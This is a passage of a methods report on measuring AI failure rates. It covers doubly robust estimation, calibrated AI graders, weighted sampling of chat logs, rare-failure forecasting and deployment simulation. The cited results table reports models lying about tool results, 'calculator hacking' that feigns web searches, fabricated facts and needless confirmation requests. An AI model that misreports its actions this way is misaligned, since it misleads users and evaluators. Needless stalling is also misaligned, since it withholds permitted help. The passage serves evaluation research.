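The estimator comes from research on missing data. According to Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, Robins and colleagues introduced this class of estimators in 1994, and Scharfstein and colleagues noticed in 1999 that only one of the two models needs to be correct. Chen, Li and Wu tested the estimator in simulated surveys by leaving an important variable out of either the weighting model or the prediction model. Each method used alone failed when its own model lacked the variable, but the doubly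 robust estimate stayed accurate in both cases. However, the standard confidence intervals were too narrow when the weighting model was wrong, so they overstated the estimate's precision. The simulations didn't include a case with both models wrong.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a closely related method of the same name. It estimates an average by taking the mean prediction on a large unlabelled sample and subtracting the mean prediction error on a small labelled one. This is the doubly robust formula with every weight equal to 1. The basic version assumes that both samples come from the same population. When they do, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the grader is. Applying the method to the invented assistant's test and logs would give the result in the last row of the table.

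When the samples come from one population, the method can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In one application, Angelopoulos and colleagues used human classifications of galaxy images to test whether more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 labels with an image model's predictions and 449 without them. Across their applications, intervals based on predictions alone missed the true value.

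It is harder to benefit from a grader's predictions when failures are rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the combined estimate when the grader answers only "failure" or "no failure". Suppose people score 2,000 random conversations from actual use, the failure rate is 3.45%, and the grader catches 80% of failures. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of conversations without a failure, the variance is about 20% lower than with the human scores alone. If it wrongly flags 3%, the variance is about 8% higher, so the developer would do better to use the human scores alone.

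The remedy is to turn the verdicts into probabilities. With a 3% false-alarm rate, about 49% of flagged conversations are real failures, and so are 0.7% of unflagged ones. Using these two figures as the predictions reduces the variance by about 37% compared with using human scores alone.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also extended the method to covariate shift by weighting the prediction errors. They tested this on census data, using a labelled random sample and an unlabelled sample drawn with a weight of 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. They needed 177 labels instead of 282 to detect a relationship between age and income. They knew the correct weights in this test. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) notes that when the weights are estimated, plain weighting is highly sensitive to errors in them. The doubly robust approach is useful because good predictions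 reduce the effect of these errors.

### Simulated raters with different backgrounds

Sometimes the outcome depends on who judges it, as when people of different ages or backgrounds disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The people a developer pays to rate answers may not resemble its users. To address this, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, prompted a language model to rate answers as a person with given demographic characteristics would, and used these "persona" ratings to help predict human ones. Their weights correct for differences in both conversations and raters, and for raters who drop out. They trained the models on some of the labelled data and applied them to the rest, in rotation, so that they never corrected a prediction using ratings the model had learned from.

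They tested the method on three datasets:

- **Synthetic** consisted entirely of invented data, so they knew the correct weights and predictions.
- **PRISM** used 1,000 real conversations, with helpfulness rated from 1 to 100. The "human" ratings came from GPT-5. The labelled conversations were about controversial topics, while those in the target had no set topic.
- **DICES** used 300 real conversations, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. The labelled conversations each contained one type of harm, while those in the target were more complex and contained several.

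For the two datasets with real conversations, they varied the shift by mixing different proportions of target conversations into the labelled sample. They also varied the raters' demographics between those reported for DICES and those of the US population. To simulate dropout, they hid ratings with a probability based on GPT-5's refusals in PRISM and on raters' reported understanding of the task in DICES. They made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the human ratings.

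The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true average rating, across all conditions:

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the persona ratings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, a later version | 56% | 66% | 40% |
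| Doubly robust, weights built from two models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

On PRISM, weighting alone was off by 25 points on the 100-point scale, while the plain average of the human ratings was off by only 1.3 and the best doubly robust version by 0.5. The two doubly robust versions estimate the weights differently. One divides a density ratio by an estimated probability that the rater finishes, which can be unstable for text. The other learns the combined weight in a single step. Using the single-step method raised coverage on DICES from 32% to 86%, so the quality of the weights still matters a great deal.

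Even the best version's intervals fell short of 95% coverage on DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings. On PRISM and DICES, its intervals were reliable only when the shift was moderate and the persona ratings had a correlation of at least about 0.65 with the human ratings. Actual language models had lower correlations on DICES, at 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. Several still gave about the same coverage as artificial persona ratings with a correlation of 0.6. Newer models may imitate raters better, but a developer would have to check that for its own users.

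Shi, Liu and Zhou used data in which the shift had happened naturally. They took human votes from an early period of Chatbot Arena, the ranking site now called LMArena, and AI graders' labels from a middle period. From these they estimated how well a score trained on the AI labels would predict human votes in a later period. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. The corrected estimate was 0.848, with an interval of 0.814 to 0.881. The later votes gave about 0.81, slightly below the interval and closer to the uncorrected estimate of about 0.80. In a second study, on census incomes, the correction helped a lot. It moved the estimate from 0.707 to 0.866, and the actual outcomes gave 0.855. They caution that the figures from the actual outcomes measure a slightly different quantity from the estimates, so neither comparison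 is a strict test.

### Reweighted logs and calibrated graders

Doubly robust estimates did not beat the alternatives in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, although Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had expected them to. The researchers had five configurations of language models answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, graded every answer, and the researchers treated GPT-5's scores as the truth.

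They first tried to evaluate each configuration using answers already logged from one of them. Each logged answer's weight was the probability that the new configuration would write it, divided by the probability that the old one would. These weights correct for a change of model, but they can fail in the same way as weights that correct for a change of users. The weighted estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The estimates had looked reliable because stabilising the weights had raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the sample to over 80%.

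Landesberg and Narayan found two causes. First, for every configuration they wanted to judge except a copy of the original, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were typical of that configuration. Second, the calculated probabilities were unreliable. Even for the copy, the raw weights gave an effective sample size of 26%, when it should have been almost 100%.

Generating new answers and grading them worked much better. The raw grades ordered 91% of pairs correctly, but their 95% intervals never contained the true average score. Landesberg and Narayan then calibrated the grader, using a subset of GPT-5's scores to learn what score to expect for a given grade and answer length. This raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 94%. After they also corrected for the remaining error and accounted for uncertainty in the calibration, about 95% of the intervals contained the true average. Calibration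 mattered far more for estimating average scores than for ranking. The experiment compared the grader with GPT-5 rather than with people, so it shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's scores, but not that either model agrees with users.

A doubly robust estimate, which added weighted logs to the calibrated grades, did no better than the grades alone. It put 94.1% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94.4%, because the bad weights only added noise. A developer with a new model can avoid such weights by generating new answers. But new answers don't correct for a different mix of users, which still requires either weights or a sample of actual conversations.

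Calibration can also fail when the share of positive outcomes changes. In a separate experiment on pairs of answers, the first answer won 51% of the time in the test data. Landesberg and Narayan's estimate was 14 percentage points too low when they calibrated on data in which the first answer won 30% of the time, and 14 points too high when it won 70%. An older method, which corrects for how often the grader misses wins and how often it reports false ones, had an average error below 0.7 points. But when the calibration data matched the test data, the older method's typical error was more than three times that of calibration. The older method is safer when failures are much more common in use than in the test, provided that the grader's two error rates stay the same.

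### When the weights and predictions are wrong together

The weights and the predictions often share a weakness because the developer builds them from the same information. In the earlier example with beginners, weighting by group gave a failure rate of 3.45% instead of the true 4.6% because the weights left out users' experience. A model that predicts failure from the user's group would also give 3.45%, and so would the doubly robust estimate.

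A grader that reads the conversations can recover part of the difference. Suppose it is accurate for groups A and B, catches half of the failures in group C and raises no false alarms. It flags 6.25% of group C's conversations in actual use, and the correction for missed failures, estimated from the test, adds 4 points. Group C's estimated failure rate is then 10.25% and the overall estimate is 4.0%, about halfway between the weighted estimate and the true rate.

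The weights and the predicted outcomes are most likely to fail on the same inputs for under-represented groups, where weights are large and graders may have had little relevant training data. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had AI graders score identical content in 23 languages, using professional translations. The graders gave higher scores in languages with less training data, by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. With one pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. On safety questions, one grader passed 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

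The usual check, which measures how often a grader prefers the better of two answers, would not have revealed this. This grader preferred the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues point out that a grader can rank answers correctly within each language while scoring all the answers in one language too high. If group C writes mostly in such a language, the grader will miss failures in the group that has the most failures. In the last row of the earlier table, group C makes up 5% of the test but causes two-thirds of the error.

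Developers should therefore check the grader separately for each group. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the grader and its prompt in every language before deployment. Landesberg and Narayan suggest comparing the average grade with 50 to 200 trusted scores for each model, period or group of users. In their experiment, this check showed that a grader had overrated a deliberately unhelpful configuration by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

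When failures are rare, 50 human scores may be too few to check the grader. If the grader misses half of group C's failures, a random sample of 50 of the group's conversations contains about two missed failures on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. A sample of 200 would almost certainly reveal the problem, but would measure the grader's error only to within about 2.7 percentage points. Measuring it to within one point would take nearly 1,500 human-scored conversations from group C, three times as many as the whole test contains.

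## Sampling and weighting logged user traffic

The methods so far make a test resemble actual use. If a system is already in use, its developer can instead grade a sample of the answers it gave to real users. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Decide whether the failure rate is per turn, per conversation or per user, and for what period.
2. List everything the log leaves out.
3. Give every remaining unit a chance of selection above zero, and record that chance.
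4. Draw the sample at random, using those chances.
5. Grade every sampled unit under one fixed rule.
6. Weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection.
7. Adjust the weights for users who are missing from the log.

If πᵢ is the chance of selecting unit i, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate after step 6 is

Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ)

A turn with a 1 in 500 chance of selection is given a weight of 500. These weights are again importance weights, but the developer doesn't have to estimate the selection chances because it chose them. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this kind of procedure every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

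### Turns, conversations or users

An assistant's measured failure rate can depend heavily on whether it is averaged over turns or over users. Suppose 10% of users produce 70% of the turns. The assistant fails in 0.5% of their turns, perhaps because they have learned what it does well, and in 2% of everyone else's. The average over turns is 0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.95%. The average over users is 0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 2% = 1.85%, almost twice as high.

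A developer can estimate both the failure rate across all turns and the average failure rate across users from one random sample of turns. In a sample of 10,000 turns, about 7,000 come from heavy users and contain 35 failures, and 3,000 come from other users and contain 60. The failure rate across all turns is therefore 95 in 10,000, or 0.95%. To average over users, the developer divides each turn's weight by the number of turns its user sent that month. If heavy users sent 210 turns each and other users sent 10 each, the average is 1.85%.

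A third figure is the share of users who experience at least one failure. If failures are independent, this is 65% of the heavy users and 18% of the others in one month, or 23% of all users. Over two months it would be 39% of all users, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the period. The rate per turn suits counting failures, and the average over users describes how well the assistant serves a typical person. When a single occurrence of a harm is serious, the share of users affected seems the most relevant.

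OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how much rates can differ between users and messages. It estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicide, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. This threefold gap can't be attributed to counting users rather than messages alone, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

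Privacy rules sometimes restrict researchers to measuring conversations rather than users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they could not say what share of users had such a conversation.

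### Exclusions and chances of selection

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) list their exclusions in unusual detail in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Their main sample of about 1.1 million messages left out business and education plans, users who had opted out of training, users who said they were under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, employees' traffic and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

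Some exclusions matter more for one kind of failure than for another, so each exclusion is worth checking against each kind. If a developer bans people for extracting dangerous instructions, a log that excludes banned accounts will lack many of the conversations in which the model gave those instructions. Leaving out conversations with attachments removes users who upload a medical record and ask what it means.

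The chance of selection also has to include every stage of sampling. For example, if a log kept 10% of turns in May and 2% in June, and the developer grades one in 100 of the stored turns, a turn's chance of being graded is 1 in 1,000 for May and 1 in 5,000 for June. Without weights, May would count five times too much relative to June. Chatterji and colleagues drew from a table that was itself a sample, and the share of messages it kept had changed over time, so they adjusted their weights to match the total number of messages sent.

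Sampling by conversation has a similar effect. Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations at random and then one message from each. A message in a 20-message conversation is then one-twentieth as likely to be picked as a message in a one-message conversation. To estimate a rate per message from such a sample, the developer has to weight each message by the number of messages in its conversation.

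### Many turns from the same user

Turns from one user tend to resemble each other, because the same person asks about the same things in the same style. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two turns from the same user. If the developer grades m turns from one user, the variance of their sum consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that user's average:

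(σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the same correction that Kaur applies to paraphrased prompts. It tells the developer how many times larger the variance is than for independent turns. With ρ = 0.05, the value of 10,000 graded turns depends heavily on how many people sent them:

| Turns graded | Design effect | Equivalent independent turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 10,000 users | 1 | 10,000 |
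| 5 from each of 2,000 users | 1.2 | 8,333 |
| 50 from each of 200 users | 3.45 | 2,899 |
| 200 from each of 50 users | 10.95 | 913 |

In the last row, grading more turns from the same 50 people would hardly help, because as m grows, the equivalent number approaches but never exceeds 50/ρ, or 1,000.

For rare failures, ρ is often much smaller than 0.05. If users differ only in their failure rate, with some at 0.5% and others at 2%, as in the earlier example, ρ is about 0.005. Even so, 200 turns per user would double the variance.

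When users send different numbers of turns and the developer grades everything sent by a random sample of users, the average number of turns per user is too low a value for m. In the same example, users send an average of 30 turns, but averaging each sender's total over all turns gives 150, which is the better value. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is then about 8.5, compared with about 2.5 for m = 30.

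A very large service can mostly avoid the problem by sampling individual turns. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a random sample of 10,000 would rarely include two from the same person. The design effect matters more when the deployment is small, such as an assistant used by 50 doctors, or when the developer samples whole accounts.

Limiting the number of turns per user also improves precision. One of Chatterji and colleagues' samples had at most six messages from each user. Under that limit, each turn from a user who sent 210 has a 6 in 210 chance of being sampled, while each turn from a user who sent 10 has a 6 in 10 chance. Estimating a rate per turn then requires weights that differ by a factor of 21, which loses some of the precision gained. Whichever design the developer uses, a safe way to compute the confidence interval is to repeatedly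 resample whole users, rather than single turns, and measure how much the estimate varies.

### Oversampling for rare failures

In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, an account of how YouTube measures how common rule-breaking videos are, Liu (2019) says that keeping the relative error within 20% takes roughly 100 positive cases. For a failure that occurs 11 times in 100,000 conversations, a random sample would need about 910,000 conversations. A filter that picks out suspicious conversations can greatly reduce that number.

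Suppose a filter flags 1% of traffic. The assistant fails in 1% of flagged conversations and in one in 100,000 of the rest, which gives an overall rate of 11.0 per 100,000. The developer can grade 10,000 conversations and then weight the two groups back to their true shares:

| Conversations graded | Expected failures found | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 1.1 | 10.5 |
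| 5,000 flagged, 5,000 unflagged | 50 | 4.6 |
| 2,400 flagged, 7,600 unflagged | 24 | 4.1 |
| 9,900 flagged, 100 unflagged | 99 | 31.3 |

The even split reduces the variance about fivefold. About 90% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, because each failure found there represents so many conversations. The sample in the last row contains the most failures but gives the worst estimate, with nine times the variance of a random sample.

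The best allocation follows the same rule as for a newly designed test. Liu shows that when failures are rare, this means sampling each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its failure rate. Flagged conversations fail 1,000 times as often here, so the developer should sample them at about 32 times the rate, which gives the third row. An even split is nearly as good and doesn't require knowing the failure rates in advance.

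The standard error calculated from the sample can be far too small. There is a 95% chance that 5,000 unflagged conversations contain no failures. In that case, the estimate is about 10 per 100,000, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.4, as if the developer knew that the unflagged group had no failures. If they contain one failure, the estimate jumps to about 30. Finding no failures in 5,000 unflagged conversations rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 60 per 100,000 in that group. Lowering that limit to 10 would take 30,000 conversations with no failures.

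Liu found the same problem on a smaller scale. In a simulated example with an average of 6.7 positives in the low-risk group, about a third of samples had five or fewer, and those samples gave standard errors at least 9% too small. For YouTube's videos, Liu prefers the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary cases to each group before computing the uncertainty.

Dobi and colleagues note that worse risk scores usually widen the interval around an estimate rather than bias it. This holds as long as everything the filter misses can still enter the sample. Pinterest draws each item with a probability proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps the probability above zero for the safest-looking content. Liu recommends drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample without regard to the score, because people who post forbidden videos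 learn what the classifier misses.

User feedback may be a poor way to find harmful content. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for the harms studied. A developer who oversampled conversations with thumbs-down ratings would leave most of these conversations in the unflagged group. Pinterest's estimates likewise correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

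### False alarms and missing grades

An AI grader can do more damage to a rare failure rate than sampling does. Let r be the share of failures the grader catches and f the share of harmless conversations it wrongly marks as failures. For a true rate θ, Dobi and colleagues give the measured rate as

r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

If the true failure rate θ is 11 per 100,000, and the detector catches 90% of failures (r) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else (f), the measured rate is about 110 per 100,000, ten times the true rate. False alarms add about 100 per 100,000 to the measured rate, far more than the roughly 1 per 100,000 that missed failures remove.

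Pinterest has a correction ready for when false alarms become too common relative to the measured rate. It solves the equation for θ:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction works only if the developer knows f very precisely. If f is really 0.1% but a validation study estimates it at 0.09%, the corrected rate is 22 per 100,000, twice the true rate.

When failures are rare, it is safer to have people check every conversation the grader marks as a failure. In the sample of 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations, the grader would mark about 55, of which about 45 are real failures. People can read 55 conversations quickly and remove the false alarms. To account for the failures the grader misses, the developer can use human grades to estimate r, the share of real failures the grader catches, and divide the confirmed failure rate by r. Those human grades should come from conversations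 drawn with the same known chances as the main sample. Dobi and colleagues warn that validation sets chosen for convenience misstate the error rates when the grader's mistakes are related to risk or exposure.

Missing grades can also bias the estimate. In Liu's example, a video that breaks the rules takes longer to review, so an early calculation leaves it out. An AI grader may similarly decline to score the most disturbing conversations. If the gaps depend only on the filter's score, the developer can correct for them by post-stratifying on bands of that score. If they depend on whether the system failed, Liu sees no statistical correction and advises waiting until few grades are missing.

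### Failures too rare to count

Even a very large sample contains few cases of the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 turns from GPT-5.4 and measured extremist content at 4.6 per 100,000, or about 32 cases. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence about a failure rarer than about 1.4 per 100,000, because they would shift the odds between any such rate and half of it by a factor of two at most.

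Two methods get more information from each request by estimating how likely it is to produce a bad answer. If an evaluator checks only one answer, a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer will almost always look safe.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability, p, for a few hundred requests and use how it rises among the riskiest ones to extrapolate to many more. For example, if the riskiest 1% of requests have p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, the riskiest 0.01% have p of at least 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest 0.001% have at least 1.7%, which is the forecast for the worst request out of 100,000. In practice, the method converts p to the score −ln(−ln p) and fits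 a line to the ten highest scores, because extreme value theory predicts a straight line among the highest scores for many distributions.

The same curve also gives the share of requests with p above some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is bad. That chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all requests, and it can be high even if p is small for every request.

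Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword instead of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst request would succeed more than half of the time.

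Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the cost of measuring p for each request. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, let that version answer, and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's probability of harm. This method applies importance weighting to answers instead of inputs.

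They tested the method on five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, by comparing its estimates with the results of 10,000 ordinary answers per request. The two generally agreed, even though the method used 1,000 samples or fewer. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, but over 10,000 tries per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The comparison can't check the lowest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹², because 10,000 answers would almost never include a case that rare.

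Both methods depend on the requests the evaluator supplies. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and note that attackers may adapt. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to break the model, and found that the probability of harm could shift by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were good, but the split was random, so nearly every original request must have had rewordings in both parts. Predicting the worst cases for new requests would be a harder test.

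These methods estimate h(x) for given inputs but do not estimate P(x). A developer can apply Angell and colleagues' method to a log by sampling requests with known probabilities, estimating h(x) for each one and taking the weighted average of the estimates. This removes the error due to random variation in the model's answers, but not the error due to which requests are sampled. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial systems usually lack.

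### Adjusting for consent and product tier

Once the graded sample represents the log, the developer can adjust it to represent all users. The final weight for a unit in group g is

1 / (chance of selection × share of group g's use that is in the log)

In the earlier example, the invented assistant's three groups had different consent rates, and the failure rate in the log was 2.9%. Dividing each conversation's weight by its group's consent rate brings the estimate back to 3.45%, because consent there depends only on the group.

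The developer usually knows more about the missing users than an outside researcher would. Chatterji and colleagues had a separate data set listing the daily message count, country, subscription plan, sign-up date and self-reported age band of every account on a consumer plan. A developer could compile comparable data without reading any messages, and use it to calculate what share of each combination of plan, country and age is in the log.

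Weighting cannot correct for a product tier that is absent from the log. The developer can report a rate for consumer plans only, or ask some business customers to permit grading of a small sample of their conversations. Temporary chats are also absent, even for users who otherwise consent. Weighting by user group assumes that people use temporary chats for the same things as their saved chats.

### Choosing the time window

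The sampling window should cover whole weeks, since weekend use differs from weekday use. Chatterji and colleagues smooth most of their figures over 28 days, or four whole weeks. If a developer grades 1,000 turns every day but traffic halves at weekends, each weekend turn is twice as likely to be selected as a weekday turn and should get half the weight.

Longer sampling windows capture more failures but average over changes in how people use the system. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 47% to 27%, and technical help dropped from 12% of use to around 5%. Requests for images and other media spiked in April 2025 after a new image generator came out. A failure rate averaged over that year would reflect an outdated mix of uses.

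The failure rate itself also moves. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category of failure, the rate varied more within one model's time in use than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this. The usual confidence interval for a single week covers chance in which turns the developer drew, and not the difference between that week and the next one. Reporting each week's rate next to the average gives readers some idea of that difference. (The next section considers how recent the data should be for forecasting a new model's failures.)

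Trends in logged conversations are harder to interpret if the people in the log change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying patterns became more common over a year of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. One possible reason they give is a change in who submits feedback.

### Privacy limits on user attributes

Developers may not be allowed to see the user attributes most related to failure. Chatterji and colleagues analyzed the occupation and education of about 130,000 users through a data clean room, a system that runs approved calculations on two parties' data without showing either party the other's records. The system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. If 99 anesthesiologists used ChatGPT, the results could include them only in a broader category, such as "medical professionals," or would have to omit them.

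Post-stratification can work under such rules because it needs only the number of graded conversations and failures in each cell. But the threshold removes small cells, so a rare group with a high failure rate may be merged into a larger one, which biases the estimate just as merging groups B and C did. Without user identifiers, the developer also cannot tell which turns came from the same person or calculate the design effect. One solution is to sample at most one conversation per user before deleting the identifiers, and to store each conversation's chance of selection with it.

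European law further limits the use of sensitive attributes such as health, ethnic origin and religion. A new Article 4a of the EU's AI Act allows their use to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases. The article is part of a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the conditions for providers of high-risk systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be insufficient for the purpose, and the provider must restrict reuse, secure the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

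Comparing failure rates between ethnic groups fits that article's purpose fairly well. Using ethnicity only to weight an overall failure rate is less clearly bias detection, and the duty to delete the data would make it hard to reuse the records for next quarter's weights. Age band, country and subscription plan are not sensitive categories in this sense, so most developers will probably have to weight on those and on conversation topic.

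## Testing a new model on past conversations

A developer about to release a new model may have millions of logged conversations, but older models wrote the answers in them, so grading those answers measures the older models' failure rates. Deployment simulation keeps a logged conversation up to a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published the method in June 2026 and revised the paper in July. They also compared the failure rates it forecast with those OpenAI measured after release.

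### From old conversations to a checked forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the conversation prefix) and remove everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
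4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind and grade the answers. The share of answers with a given failure is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and report how far off the forecasts were.

The prefixes are a random sample of logged use, so the developer doesn't need importance weights to make them resemble the log. They also give the model few clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were real or came from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the paper. It gave the same label to at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations,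 largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

The simulation covers only one answer per conversation. Any earlier answers in the prefix come from the old model, so the simulation can't show where the conversation would have gone if the new model had answered from the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Which conversations the study used

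Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers. The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, since those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

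Besides the Temporary Chats, employees' traffic and conversations with attachments mentioned in the previous section, the researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), traffic through the API (the interface that other companies build on) and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded the same things from the conversations they used to check the forecasts.

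### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

When a failure's actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers could compare simulation with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts, real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Rates in these categories changed by that much 13 times over three releases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts for seven (54%).

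Much of this gap comes from extremist content, which accounts for three of the 13 changes. No model produced any on the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change and was counted as wrong all three times. Simulation was right all three times, but its predictions depended on a difference of about one case in 200,000 conversations, by a rough calculation from the published rates. Without extremism, simulation is right on nine of the ten changes and the Challenging Prompts on seven.

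For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the Challenging Prompts in nine. A developer doesn't know before release which failures will change a lot, so the overall scores also matter. Simulation was right in 20 of all 27 cases and the prompts in 16. Simulation also has a practical advantage, because a developer can use one sample of conversations for every kind of failure.

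### Predicting the rates themselves

Across all three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the blog post gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Even a crude forecast will do well on these measures, because some failures are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the rates published by Williams and colleagues give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The median errors are also almost the same, at factors of 1.47 and 1.53.

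The average hides some large differences. This table gives seven of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 answers:

| Failure | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
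| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21: OpenAI would have expected about 12 cases in the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, but there were about 250. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

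Before seeing the outcomes, they had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates. They scored each forecast p against the actual rate q with the negative log-likelihood,

−[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)]

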